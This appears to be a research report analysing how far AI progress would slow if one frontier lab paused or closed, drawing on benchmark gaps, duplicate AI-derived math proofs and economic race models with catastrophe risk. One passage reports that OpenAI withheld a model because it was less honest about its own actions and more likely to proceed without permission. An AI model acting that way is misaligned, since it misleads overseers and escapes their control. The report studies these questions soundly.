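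The index probably couldn't detect an effect like that. Suppose Meta had been one of five equal labs that pooled their research, with as much duplicated work as Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho found in chess software. Losing Meta would slow the field by about 8%, or just over one point a year, which is less than the uncertainty in a single model's score. New methods could also have hidden a slowdown, since Epoch AI found that the pace of progress nearly doubled starting in April 2024.

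Meta also kept its chips, and in 2025 it recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. A lab that closed would instead release its chips and put its staff on the job market, so Meta's poor year may have slowed its rivals in ways that a real exit would not.

Muse Spark cut Meta's lag to 4.6 months. By 4 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, ranked Meta third among all labs, ahead of Google. In the simplest patent-race models, a company as far behind as Meta was gives up for good. A company with Meta's money can evidently recover, so there are more potential replacements for a removed lab than a list of the current leaders would suggest.

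### OpenAI withholds a model

OpenAI was a much more important competitor when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October 2026. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported on 28 September that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but also less honest about what it had done and more likely to go ahead without permission.

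Google gave partners access to Gemini 4 Argon two days later and released it to the public on 13 October, but it didn't beat the original GPT-6 Astra. On 23 October the record was still 169, shared by Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic raised it to 174 with Fable 5.2 on 9 November, six weeks after OpenAI's announcement. By 26 November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked it first on their benchmark of professional work, ahead of Fable 5.2 and Google's new Gemini 4 Neon.

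These dates give a range for the delay. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have scored between 169 and 174 and come out in October, the public waited between nine days and about six weeks longer for a model that good, and got it from Anthropic instead of OpenAI. If the withheld model would have scored above 174, the wait was longer.

That estimate is about a product launch, and a lab that withholds a product is still in the race. OpenAI could still study the model and use what it had learned, and it said it would work on making later, more capable models safer. Axios reported that OpenAI already had an unreleased model more powerful than GPT-6 Astra in early September. If OpenAI had actually closed on 28 September, GPT-6.2 Astra would not have appeared in November.

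The rivals' releases don't show how they would respond to an exit either. Google can't have built Argon in the two days after the announcement, and Anthropic was probably already well into developing Fable 5.2. Any change in their spending or caution would affect models that come out months later. By then, it would be hard to tell whether the change came from this decision or from OpenAI's other recent decisions to pause development, mentioned in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026).

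Fable 5.2 scored about six points above the trend line that Epoch had fitted to earlier record-holders, which put it five months ahead of that trend. The frontier therefore sped up in the weeks after OpenAI held back its model. Holding it back may still have had an effect, because nobody knows what the record would have been if OpenAI had released it.

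## Whether matching results from AI labs are independent

A short gap between two AI labs' results shows that the first lab was replaceable only if the second would have finished at about the same time without it. Suppose one lab demonstrates a new kind of model in month 24 and a rival releases its own version in month 28. If the rival had been developing the idea separately for two years, losing the first lab would have caused a delay of four months. If the rival instead started on the day of the demonstration, and would otherwise have started in month 40, it would have finished in month 44, a delay of 20 months, but outsiders would see the same four-month gap in both cases.

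The difference is the time that the first lab saved the second:

*counterfactual delay = observed gap + time the first lab saved the runner-up*

That saving was zero in the first case and 16 months in the second. The formula assumes that no third lab would have finished sooner.

### How one success speeds up the next

A lab's breakthrough can save its rivals time even if they learn no technical details. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes a possible "four minute mile" effect, in which the breakthrough convinces other labs that they can match it, so they try much harder. The effect is named after Roger Bannister, who in May 1954 became the first person to run a mile in under four minutes. John Landy did the same 46 days later. But Landy had come within about two seconds of four minutes before Bannister's race, so he might have succeeded that summer anyway. It's just as hard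 to tell whether an AI lab would have matched a rival's breakthrough without that encouragement.

Methods also spread when researchers gossip, change employers or work backwards from what a rival has published. Epoch AI's example is AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Although little information about it was public, a small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release. They knew the problem was solvable and had some idea of how DeepMind had solved it. Seven months is therefore an estimate of how long it takes to copy a success, and a similar system could have taken much longer to appear without DeepMind.

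Copying a result can also take less computation than producing it first. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about a tenth as much computation to train as OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative. DeepSeek's own ingenuity may explain some of the saving, but a follower also avoids trying many of the approaches that failed.

Copying still takes time. Even a lab that understood a rival's method immediately might need three months for a new training run. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, so they evidently have a lot to work out for themselves. Leading labs also learn from followers, especially those that publish their models, so losing a follower could slow the leaders slightly.

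A lab can also collect a rival model's answers to many questions and train its own model on them, a practice often called *distillation*. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. Epoch AI tentatively believes that distillation can reduce the computing power a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

We can roughly estimate how much time distillation saves a follower. Suppose it lets the follower reach a given level of capability with a third of the computing power, and the follower's computing power grows 3.3-fold a year, like the supply of AI chips. Without distillation, the follower would reach that level about 11 months later, or about 6 months later if its algorithms also became three times as efficient each year. A lab that trails by 5 months with distillation might therefore trail by 11 to 16 months without it.

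But a follower loses this help only if no leading model is left to copy. If OpenAI closed, Moonshot could still learn from Claude. The followers' current lags are therefore a better guide to the delay from losing one leading lab than to the delay from losing all of them.

### Two proofs in one afternoon

Mathematics should be a good place to look for independent discoveries by AI, because it is easier to check whether two theorems match than whether two products do. AI models produced several duplicate results in 2026, but the second team often had some of the same help as the first.

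On 23 July, Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai posted a proof about *unclonable encryption*, which uses quantum physics to stop an eavesdropper from turning one encrypted message into two readable copies. Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, posted a proof of the same result three hours and 18 minutes later. UCSB's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day* reports that neither team knew about the other. A student of Ananth's discovered the overlap when he heard about Ananth and Sahai's proof in a meeting and received Ragavan's draft the same afternoon.

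But the two teams had a lot in common. They had heard about the problem at the same talk earlier that month. Both used a scheme similar to one that Anne Broadbent and several collaborators had published earlier that year, and both credited the same OpenAI model with the central idea.

Removing either team would have delayed the result by at most three hours. Without the model, neither proof would have appeared until another model or a person had the same idea. Broadbent said she would normally give this sort of problem to a graduate student, so people could probably have solved it, but more slowly. The three-hour gap is good evidence that each team was replaceable, but it isn't evidence about whether OpenAI was.

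Other duplicates came after the first lab had announced its result. By late May, an OpenAI model had solved Paul Erdős's 1946 problem of how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Aaronson, in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, calls it one of the central open problems in its field. Anthropic's model later solved it too. In August, OpenAI released ten more results, and Anthropic's model reproduced five of them.

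By then, Anthropic knew which problems an AI model could solve and what the answers were. That is a considerable advantage, because a lab without this knowledge has to choose among thousands of open problems and often has to split its effort between proving and disproving a statement. Reproducing half of OpenAI's August results shows that Anthropic had a model of roughly similar ability, provided the model hadn't read OpenAI's proofs. It doesn't show when Anthropic would have tried those problems if OpenAI hadn't solved them first.

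### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long wondered whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could "blow up", meaning that its speed in the equations would become infinite after a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven $1 million Millennium Prize Problems. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved that blowup can happen.

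About 12 hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced a closely related result, a proof of blowup for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that both groups relied heavily on a method developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. By 2023, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had shown that a version of the Euler equations can blow up if an irregular outside force pushes the fluid. The prize problem allows only a smooth outside force, so the missing step was to prove blowup with a smooth one.

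The main dates come from OpenAI and Buckmaster.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force |
| 28 August | OpenAI begins training a new model |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears a rumor that someone has solved two Millennium problems, and starts its own attempt |
| 3 September | Buckmaster writes to a mathematician at OpenAI that he has work he will publish shortly |
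| 5 September | OpenAI's agents finish their Navier–Stokes proof |
| 7 September | Buckmaster and Alpöge publish their results just before midnight |
| 8 September | OpenAI publishes its proof |

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that the company tried its new model on all the open Millennium problems. The official description of Navier–Stokes gives four versions of the problem. Solving A or B means proving that the flow always stays smooth, while solving C or D means finding a case where it breaks down. OpenAI gave these versions to separate groups of AI agents.

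Nearly 100 agents also worked on the Euler equations for about 50 hours and proved blowup without an outside force, which is a different result from Buckmaster and Alpöge's. OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler proof and passed useful ideas between the groups. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the first agents started.

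Buckmaster doubted that OpenAI had reached its result unaided. His main reason was the smooth outside force. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* explains that most experts leave this term out of the problem because they assume it doesn't affect whether the fluid blows up. Buckmaster knew of almost nobody else trying this route, and he didn't think a model given only the problem statement would find it within a few days. He and Alpöge had also been putting their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, throughout the project. Buckmaster said that he didn't know whether OpenAI had used their data and that he wasn't accusing anyone.

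OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before publication. TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI mathematician, also said his team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics and so could not have contributed much to the mathematics.

The agents could have chosen this route without seeing Buckmaster's drafts. Versions C and D of the official problem both include a smooth force, so agents told to work on every version would have considered one. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, which presumably included Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers.

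Comparing the proofs may not show whether the two groups worked independently. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the two approaches appeared to be different. But Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that only the Euler proofs were clearly different, and that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's. Two groups that start from the same published papers are likely to produce somewhat similar proofs, so the similarity can't prove that anything leaked.

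The company's statements about training data changed. It first said that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it couldn't rule this out. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, the company told the *New York Times* a day later that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system. Those two months include the breakthrough on 15 August, but the project had lasted about a year, so the second statement doesn't cover the earlier drafts.

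More records would help show whether the results were independent. TNW suggests finding out which OpenAI products and plans the pair used, whether OpenAI could train on their data, and what the agents' logs contain. In *A Modest Proposal*, Peter Woit of Columbia University urged mathematicians to demand the prompts, their dates and details of the training data.

The two sides also disagree about authorship. Buckmaster says Bubeck wanted to exclude Alpöge, while Bubeck says he only thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's proof. This dispute matters for credit but doesn't affect the estimate of delay.

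For that estimate, the rumor matters more than the drafts, and nobody disputes it. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI tried the problem because of rumors that Anthropic's models had solved a Millennium problem. The rumor was wrong, since the pair had solved the Euler problem, not Navier–Stokes, but OpenAI still spent millions of dollars on the attempt. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) compares this to computer security, where a rumor that a program has a flaw can now be enough for someone else to find the flaw with AI agents. If mathematics has become similar, a team can speed up its rivals before publishing anything.

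If Buckmaster and Alpöge had never worked on the problem, OpenAI would have had no rumor to react to on 1 September. It would still have had a new model that was unusually good at mathematics, and it would probably have tried the model on famous problems before long. A delay in the result of weeks or a few months seems more likely than one of years.

Without OpenAI, the pair might have solved Navier–Stokes themselves. They believed they had already proved an easier version with weaker friction, though they hadn't finished checking the proof. According to Forkast, Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, saw no fundamental obstacle to extending their approach to the full equations. But the pair had relied on OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's, so they would have made slower progress if OpenAI had never existed. They would have lost much less if OpenAI had closed in late August, after their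 breakthrough.

Both groups would have been in trouble without Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, whose method was unfashionable until it worked.

The 12 hours between the announcements can't be used as a runner-up gap. The two groups proved different theorems, and Buckmaster and Alpöge published earlier than planned because news of their progress had reached OpenAI. The two Euler proofs are a fairer comparison because they are at least on the same subject, and OpenAI's came about three weeks after Buckmaster and Alpöge's.

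### VP ≠ VNP

On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs of VP ≠ VNP about four hours apart. VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science. It means some polynomials in a large, natural family can't be computed with a reasonable number of additions and multiplications.

OpenAI is very unlikely to have learned the proof from Anthropic's publication. Its proof came with a version that a computer can check, and in September the company had needed 17 hours just to produce such a version of its Navier–Stokes proof. The two proofs also diverge at several key steps, though they share some ideas, according to a Chinese news report, *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026).

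miho (2026), in *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, a Czech news item, calls the two proofs independent. That may be true of the mathematics, but we would also need to know when each lab started and whether it had heard about the other's attempt. September's events showed that a rumor can be enough to start a project.

Both labs also had a public clue that the problem might be within reach. In August, a new result had raised the known minimum number of steps needed to compute the *permanent*, a quantity calculated from a square grid of numbers. Aaronson wrote in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* that this result excited him more than the others he was discussing. A lab looking for its next big problem could easily have started with that result.

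The four-hour gap might also reflect when the labs chose to publish. If OpenAI had finished its proof a week earlier and was still polishing it, Anthropic's announcement would have been a good reason to publish at once. The labs could then have finished a week apart, with OpenAI first. In either case they probably finished close together, which makes this the best of the 2026 examples for the view that leading labs can replace each other.

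### Would anyone else have built large language models?

All of these teams were using large language models. Some people on AI safety forums argue that without a few committed labs, such models might not have existed for many more years. One of them doubts that anyone else would have kept building bigger language models if OpenAI hadn't, and remembers many academics being very skeptical of *scaling laws*, the finding that models improve predictably with more data and computing power. Another points out that small teams working on unpopular ideas often made the breakthroughs, and doesn't think somebody else would have done the same work a month later if Alec Radford, who led OpenAI's first GPT model, had retired.

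A third writer emphasizes that the people who started DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic took human-level AI seriously when most researchers avoided the subject and investors showed little interest. This writer thinks ordinary businesses might have taken a few decades longer to get there, and that the delay could be five to ten years even if all three labs stopped after o1 came out. Many people had tinkered with similar ideas before o1, but other companies invested heavily only after OpenAI had shown that the approach worked.

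GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, provides some evidence. It had 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training), about ten times as many as the largest comparable earlier model. Outside estimates put the computing cost of the final training run at several million dollars. Google, Microsoft and Meta could easily have afforded that, so a lack of money can't explain why they hadn't built a model that large first.

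Other organizations took between seven months and two years to produce a model similar to GPT-3. DeepMind had trained a larger model, Gopher, by about December 2020, but didn't publish it until December 2021. The Israeli company AI21 Labs released Jurassic-1, which was about the same size as GPT-3, in August 2021. Meta released OPT-175B, a deliberate attempt to match GPT-3, in May 2022.

The gap between two labs' publications can overstate the gap between their models. DeepMind's Gopher was about seven months behind OpenAI's GPT-3, though it was published 18 months later. Seven months may still underestimate the delay that removing OpenAI would have caused, because DeepMind could read the GPT-3 paper, which described the model's design, size and training data.

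But the companies did not depend entirely on OpenAI. In the year after OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft each built a bigger language model, and Microsoft's was more than ten times GPT-2's size. GPT-2 may have encouraged them, but they had begun to scale up before GPT-3 existed. Google researchers had also invented the transformer, the design behind all of these models, in 2017. A delay of several decades is therefore hard to believe, though a delay of several years remains plausible.

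The argument is much weaker for labs that leave now. Everyone in the industry knows that large language models work, and many companies and governments are willing to pay for them. In one of the same forum discussions, another writer guessed that losing DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic together would set the field back by only a year or two.

A calculation based on computing power gives a similar answer. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI. A company with a tenth of a leader's computing power would need about 23 months to reach the leader's current level if its computing power grew 3.3-fold a year. If its algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, it would need about 12 months. Meta would need less time because it has far more computing power than MiniMax and Zhipu AI. So would anyone who took over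 the departing labs' chips. Catching up would take longer if investors lost interest after the leading labs left.

A delay of five to ten years would therefore require the remaining companies to stop growing or not know what to try next. The second is more plausible than it sounds, because Moonshot and Meta have followed close behind the leaders in 2026 but have always had leaders to follow.

If a lab had never existed, the delay would probably have been longer than the observed gaps, possibly by years. Without OpenAI, its rivals would have had no GPT-3 paper, no demonstration of o1 and none of the investment that followed ChatGPT. The gaps are a better guide to the delay if a lab closed today, because its rivals would keep what they had already gained from it. They would lose only what they would have learned from it later, and they could learn some of that from the remaining labs.

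The error could still be large if the lab was about to show the others something new. If OpenAI had closed in the summer of 2024, shortly before it released o1, its rivals would have kept matching each other's conventional models every few months. Someone measuring the gaps between those releases would not have known that reasoning models would be delayed.

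## Economic models in which one AI lab holds back

A lab might leave the race because it fears a catastrophe, and its rivals may share that fear. In the patent-race models of Loury and of Lee and Wilde, the worst that can happen to a firm is losing money. Several economists have recently added the danger of catastrophe, using models in which each lab gains by being early but a disaster at one lab ruins them all. A lab that slows down alone therefore bears the full commercial cost of waiting, while everyone shares the safety benefit.

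### Three labs and a shared danger

Gan models the period between when AI can automate the engineering work in machine learning and when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three identical labs each choose a fixed share of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Each devotes another 5% to safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. Going slower reduces the danger because the labs learn more about safety before they reach each new level of capability.

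Each lab tries to maximize

*chance that no lab causes a catastrophe × discount for waiting × (value of surviving + prize × chance of winning it)*

If each lab values surviving at 1, the prize for commercial leadership is worth 3. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning the prize. A lab that arrives a year before two rivals, who are tied with each other, wins 55% of the time.

Gan takes the starting numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Labs at full speed get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan assumes full speed means spending half of all computing power on capability research. Gan then sets the advantage of arriving early so that competing labs choose exactly that share, which makes the 18 months an input to the model.

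The main result is that the labs would take much longer under a common rule that sets the same research share for all of them to maximize their total payoff. That share is only 0.06%, the labs take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6%. If the rule can add no more than a year, they take 30 months and the chance of catastrophe is 47%.

To see why the labs don't slow down by themselves, suppose all three are at full speed and considering a month's delay. If they all waited, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe would rise from 25% to roughly 27%, a relative increase of about 8.25%. Their only loss would come from getting their payoffs a month later, which Gan puts at 0.25%. Under a common rule, they would keep adding months until the benefit of another month fell to 0.25%.

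A lab that waits alone gets a third of the benefit, or 2.75%, because it makes only its own research safer. It still loses 0.25% from the later payoff, and its chance of winning the prize falls from 33.3% to about 31.7%, which reduces its expected value of 2 by 0.05, or 2.5%. These losses total 2.75%, the same as the benefit, so the lab has no reason to slow down.

Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026. They promised safety controls and audits but no limit on speed. In the model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much by being early. If every lab raised its safety spending from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the labs would race harder, spending 75% on capability research, though the chance of catastrophe would fall to 54%. A voluntary promise to go slower wouldn't last,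 since each lab would gain by breaking it.

### When only one lab slows down

If one lab cuts its research share to 0.06% anyway, it will arrive in month 69 and have almost no chance of winning the prize. Its restraint makes a catastrophe less likely, but this raises its rivals' expected payoffs by the same percentage whether or not they slow down, so the restraint gives them no reason to change speed.

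The contest for the prize does change, because each rival now has about an even chance of winning. Delaying by a month would lower a rival's chance by about 1.9 percentage points and reduce its expected value of 2.5 by 0.056, or 2.25%. With the later payoff included, a rival now loses about 2.5% by waiting a month, instead of 2.75%.

This small change leads the rivals to cut their research share from 50% to 35%. By Gan's formula for arrival dates, they then finish in about 20 months. One lab's almost complete halt therefore delays the capability by about 2 months, compared with 51 months if all three labs did the same. If the rivals had not responded, there would be no delay, because the three identical labs would have finished on the same day.

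The chance of catastrophe falls further, from 75% to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the one under the common rule. Most of the drop comes from the assumption that each lab creates a third of the danger, because the chance would have fallen to 61% even if the rivals had stayed at full speed. If the danger depended only on the most advanced AI, one lab's restraint would achieve nothing unless its rivals responded.

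Whether the two rivals speed up or slow down also depends on the size of the prize, which Gan assumes. The same formulas imply that they would speed up if the prize were worth less than what each lab keeps by surviving.

### When a lab leaves altogether

Gan also varies the number of labs.

| Racing labs | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
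|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18.0 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% (the maximum) | 14.6 months | 81% |

Going from three labs to two adds almost 10 months, whereas one lab's restraint adds about 2, even though both cases leave two labs competing for the prize. The difference arises because Gan keeps the industry's total danger at a given speed the same when the number of labs changes. With only two labs, each is responsible for half of that danger instead of a third, so each gains more by slowing down.

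Gan does this to isolate the effect of competition, but it describes a lab closing poorly, because it implies that the closure would make the other labs' research more dangerous. Gan also gives a formula in which each lab's own danger stays the same. Under that formula, the two remaining labs' cost of waiting is again 2.5% a month, so the delay is about 2 months whether the third lab leaves or almost stops. If one of four labs left instead, the other three would race slightly harder and the capability would arrive slightly sooner.

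In Gan's model, when a lab closes, its chips disappear too. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead studies labs that share a fixed pool of resources and divide them between speed and safety. In this model, more of the pool goes to speed when more labs share it. This implies that if a lab closed and its rivals took over all its resources, the field would still slow down somewhat, because the remaining labs would put more of the pool into safety.

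### Rivals who watch each other

In Gan's model, labs choose their speed once, so they can't react if a rival later slows down. Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh have written two models in which two firms can react to each other.

In *Racing to Ruin*, both firms develop at the same fixed speed, and each decides when to stop for good. Of these models, this one comes closest to describing a lab that leaves the race. The danger comes from developing new technology, so a firm that has stopped can safely keep selling what it already has.

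After one firm stops, the other weighs the extra profit from further development against the risk of catastrophe. If development raises profits at a rate of 50% a year, for example, the remaining firm continues if the rate of catastrophe is below 50% a year. If the rate of catastrophe is higher, the firm stops as soon as it sees that its rival has stopped.

In this model, the remaining firm works at the same speed after its rival exits, so everything it goes on to build arrives on the original date, and anything beyond its stopping point never arrives. If a lab leaves while the danger is still low, its rival carries on and may go as far as it would have otherwise.

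A firm that stops first also needs its rival to notice and respond. If we read the model's unit of time as a year, racing in one numerical example would lead to catastrophe after a year on average. At that level of danger, stopping first is worthwhile if the rival takes less than 15 years on average to learn of it. If the rival learns at once, even a 5% chance that it will follow is enough. With less danger, that chance would have to be higher. Faster news can also backfire, because each firm may wait for proof that the other has stopped.

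*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that can pause AI development and resume it. They risk catastrophe only while the most advanced AI is ahead of a safety threshold. The threshold rises at a constant speed *g*, measured on a scale where a firm's maximum development speed is 1. A firm's profit rises at rate α as its own AI improves and falls at rate β as its rival's improves. The outcome depends on the average rate of catastrophe if both firms race from the threshold.

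| Rate of catastrophe | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Race, because staying at the safety threshold is not stable |
| Between the two limits | Either race or stay at the threshold, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Stay at the threshold, because constant racing is not stable |

If α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, the limits are 0.5 and 1. The paper works through a case with a rate of 0.9, in which the leading firm slows to the safe speed and lets its rival catch up. If the rival then slows down too, both firms stay safe. If the rival keeps racing, the leader resumes and gets a payoff about 1.5% lower than if it had never slowed, which is enough to deter a leader who expects the rival to keep racing.

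Irving's conditional pause would be most likely to work in this middle range, because the lab that pauses can start again if nobody follows. It works less well if rivals hide their newest models for longer, because a firm can then build a lead before anyone notices. It also depends on which lab pauses, because the leader becomes less willing to wait for a trailing firm when that firm slows down.

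### A catastrophe that cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is more pessimistic about restraint. In Tan's model, two players can each deploy a very powerful AI. If the AI is safe, the first to deploy it gets all or most of its value. If it is unsafe, both players suffer the same loss.

For example, suppose the AI would be worth 100, deploying it costs 10, and it has an even chance of being safe. If it isn't safe, each player loses 200. The first to deploy expects 50 − 100 − 10 = −60, and the other expects −100, so each player would rather go first, although both expect to lose. If each lost 2,000 instead, they would expect −960 and −1,000, and going first would still be better by 40. Both players bear the same loss whoever deploys first, so making it larger doesn't deter either of them. Tan concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work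 because they leave these payoffs unchanged.

But if neither player deployed, both would get 0, which is better than −60. The calculation leaves this out because it assumes that if one player waits, the other will deploy. Tan accepts that a leader would behave differently if it could verify that its rival would be unable to deploy for a long time. It would then wait until it expected to gain, which in this example means until the AI was worth 220. Removing a rival could therefore cause a long delay, but only if no other capable rival could still deploy first.

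The cancellation also requires both players' AI to be equally safe. If the rival's AI has only a 40% chance of being safe, a player expects −120 from letting the rival go first and −60 from going first. Going first is then better by 60 instead of 40, and it would be better by 240 if the loss from a catastrophe were 2,000. A lab that thinks its rivals are careless therefore has more reason to race the more it fears a catastrophe. But if the rival's AI has an 80% chance of being safe, the player expects −40 from waiting and −60 from going first, so the less careful lab should hold back.

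### Can restraint persuade a rival?

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that an actor who refrains from racing makes its opponents less likely to race. In their view, racing convinces an opponent that it has to race too, while restraint keeps agreements and deterrence possible. They write mainly about countries.

They illustrate the choice with payoffs. If neither side races, each gets 3. If only one races, it also gets 3 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1. They care only about the order of these numbers, but the numbers show how much influence restraint needs to have. Let *q* be the chance that the opponent refrains if we refrain, and *p* the chance that it refrains if we race. Refraining is worth 3*q* on average and racing is worth 1 + 2*p*, so refraining is better when

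*3q > 1 + 2p*

If the opponent always races when we do, *p* is 0 and refraining is better as long as *q* is above one third. If the opponent will do the same thing whatever we do, *p* equals *q*, so the condition can never hold and the argument fails. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on how to act if an opponent is certain to race regardless, because they consider such certainty unrealistic.

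Part of their case is that no real race had begun in 2025. Governments were investing little in frontier AI, for example, and researchers still moved between leading labs and countries. This is less reassuring about AI companies in 2026, whose employees describe intense pressure not to slow down alone. A lab also has to persuade several rivals at once. If each of three rivals independently had a 70% chance of following it, there would be only a 34% chance that all three would.

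### How much the assumptions decide

Gan doesn't estimate any of the main inputs from data. The length of the period and the chance of catastrophe are the AI Futures Project's judgements, and the size of the prize and the labs' research share are assumptions. Gan also assumes that each lab's computing power doubles every six months, or quadruples every year, which is at least close to the 3.3-fold yearly growth in the supply of AI chips that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

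Different inputs change the results considerably. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the period under a common rule lasts about 48 months instead of 69. If the chance is below about 12%, the model can't explain why labs would spend only half their computing power on capability research, because they would spend more even with no prize for being early. Gan infers the advantage of being early from the speed that the model assumes, though economists could try to measure it from how quickly customers switch to better AI models. The numerical examples in the other economic models are also illustrative.

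Gan probably overstates what a lab loses by holding back. A lab that stops capability research can use almost all its chips to serve customers, but the payoffs in Gan's model don't include that revenue.

The largest omission, by contrast, makes the delay look too short. The labs in Gan's model never get stuck, and they don't learn from each other except in a special case where they publish everything at once. Losing one lab therefore removes neither the chance that it would have finished early by luck nor any useful spillovers. If the three labs were instead in a memoryless race with an average wait of 18 months for the first success, losing one would lengthen the wait to 27 months even if the other two didn't react. The finding that one lab's restraint causes only about 2 months of delay depends heavily on the assumption that its rivals were going to finish on the same day.
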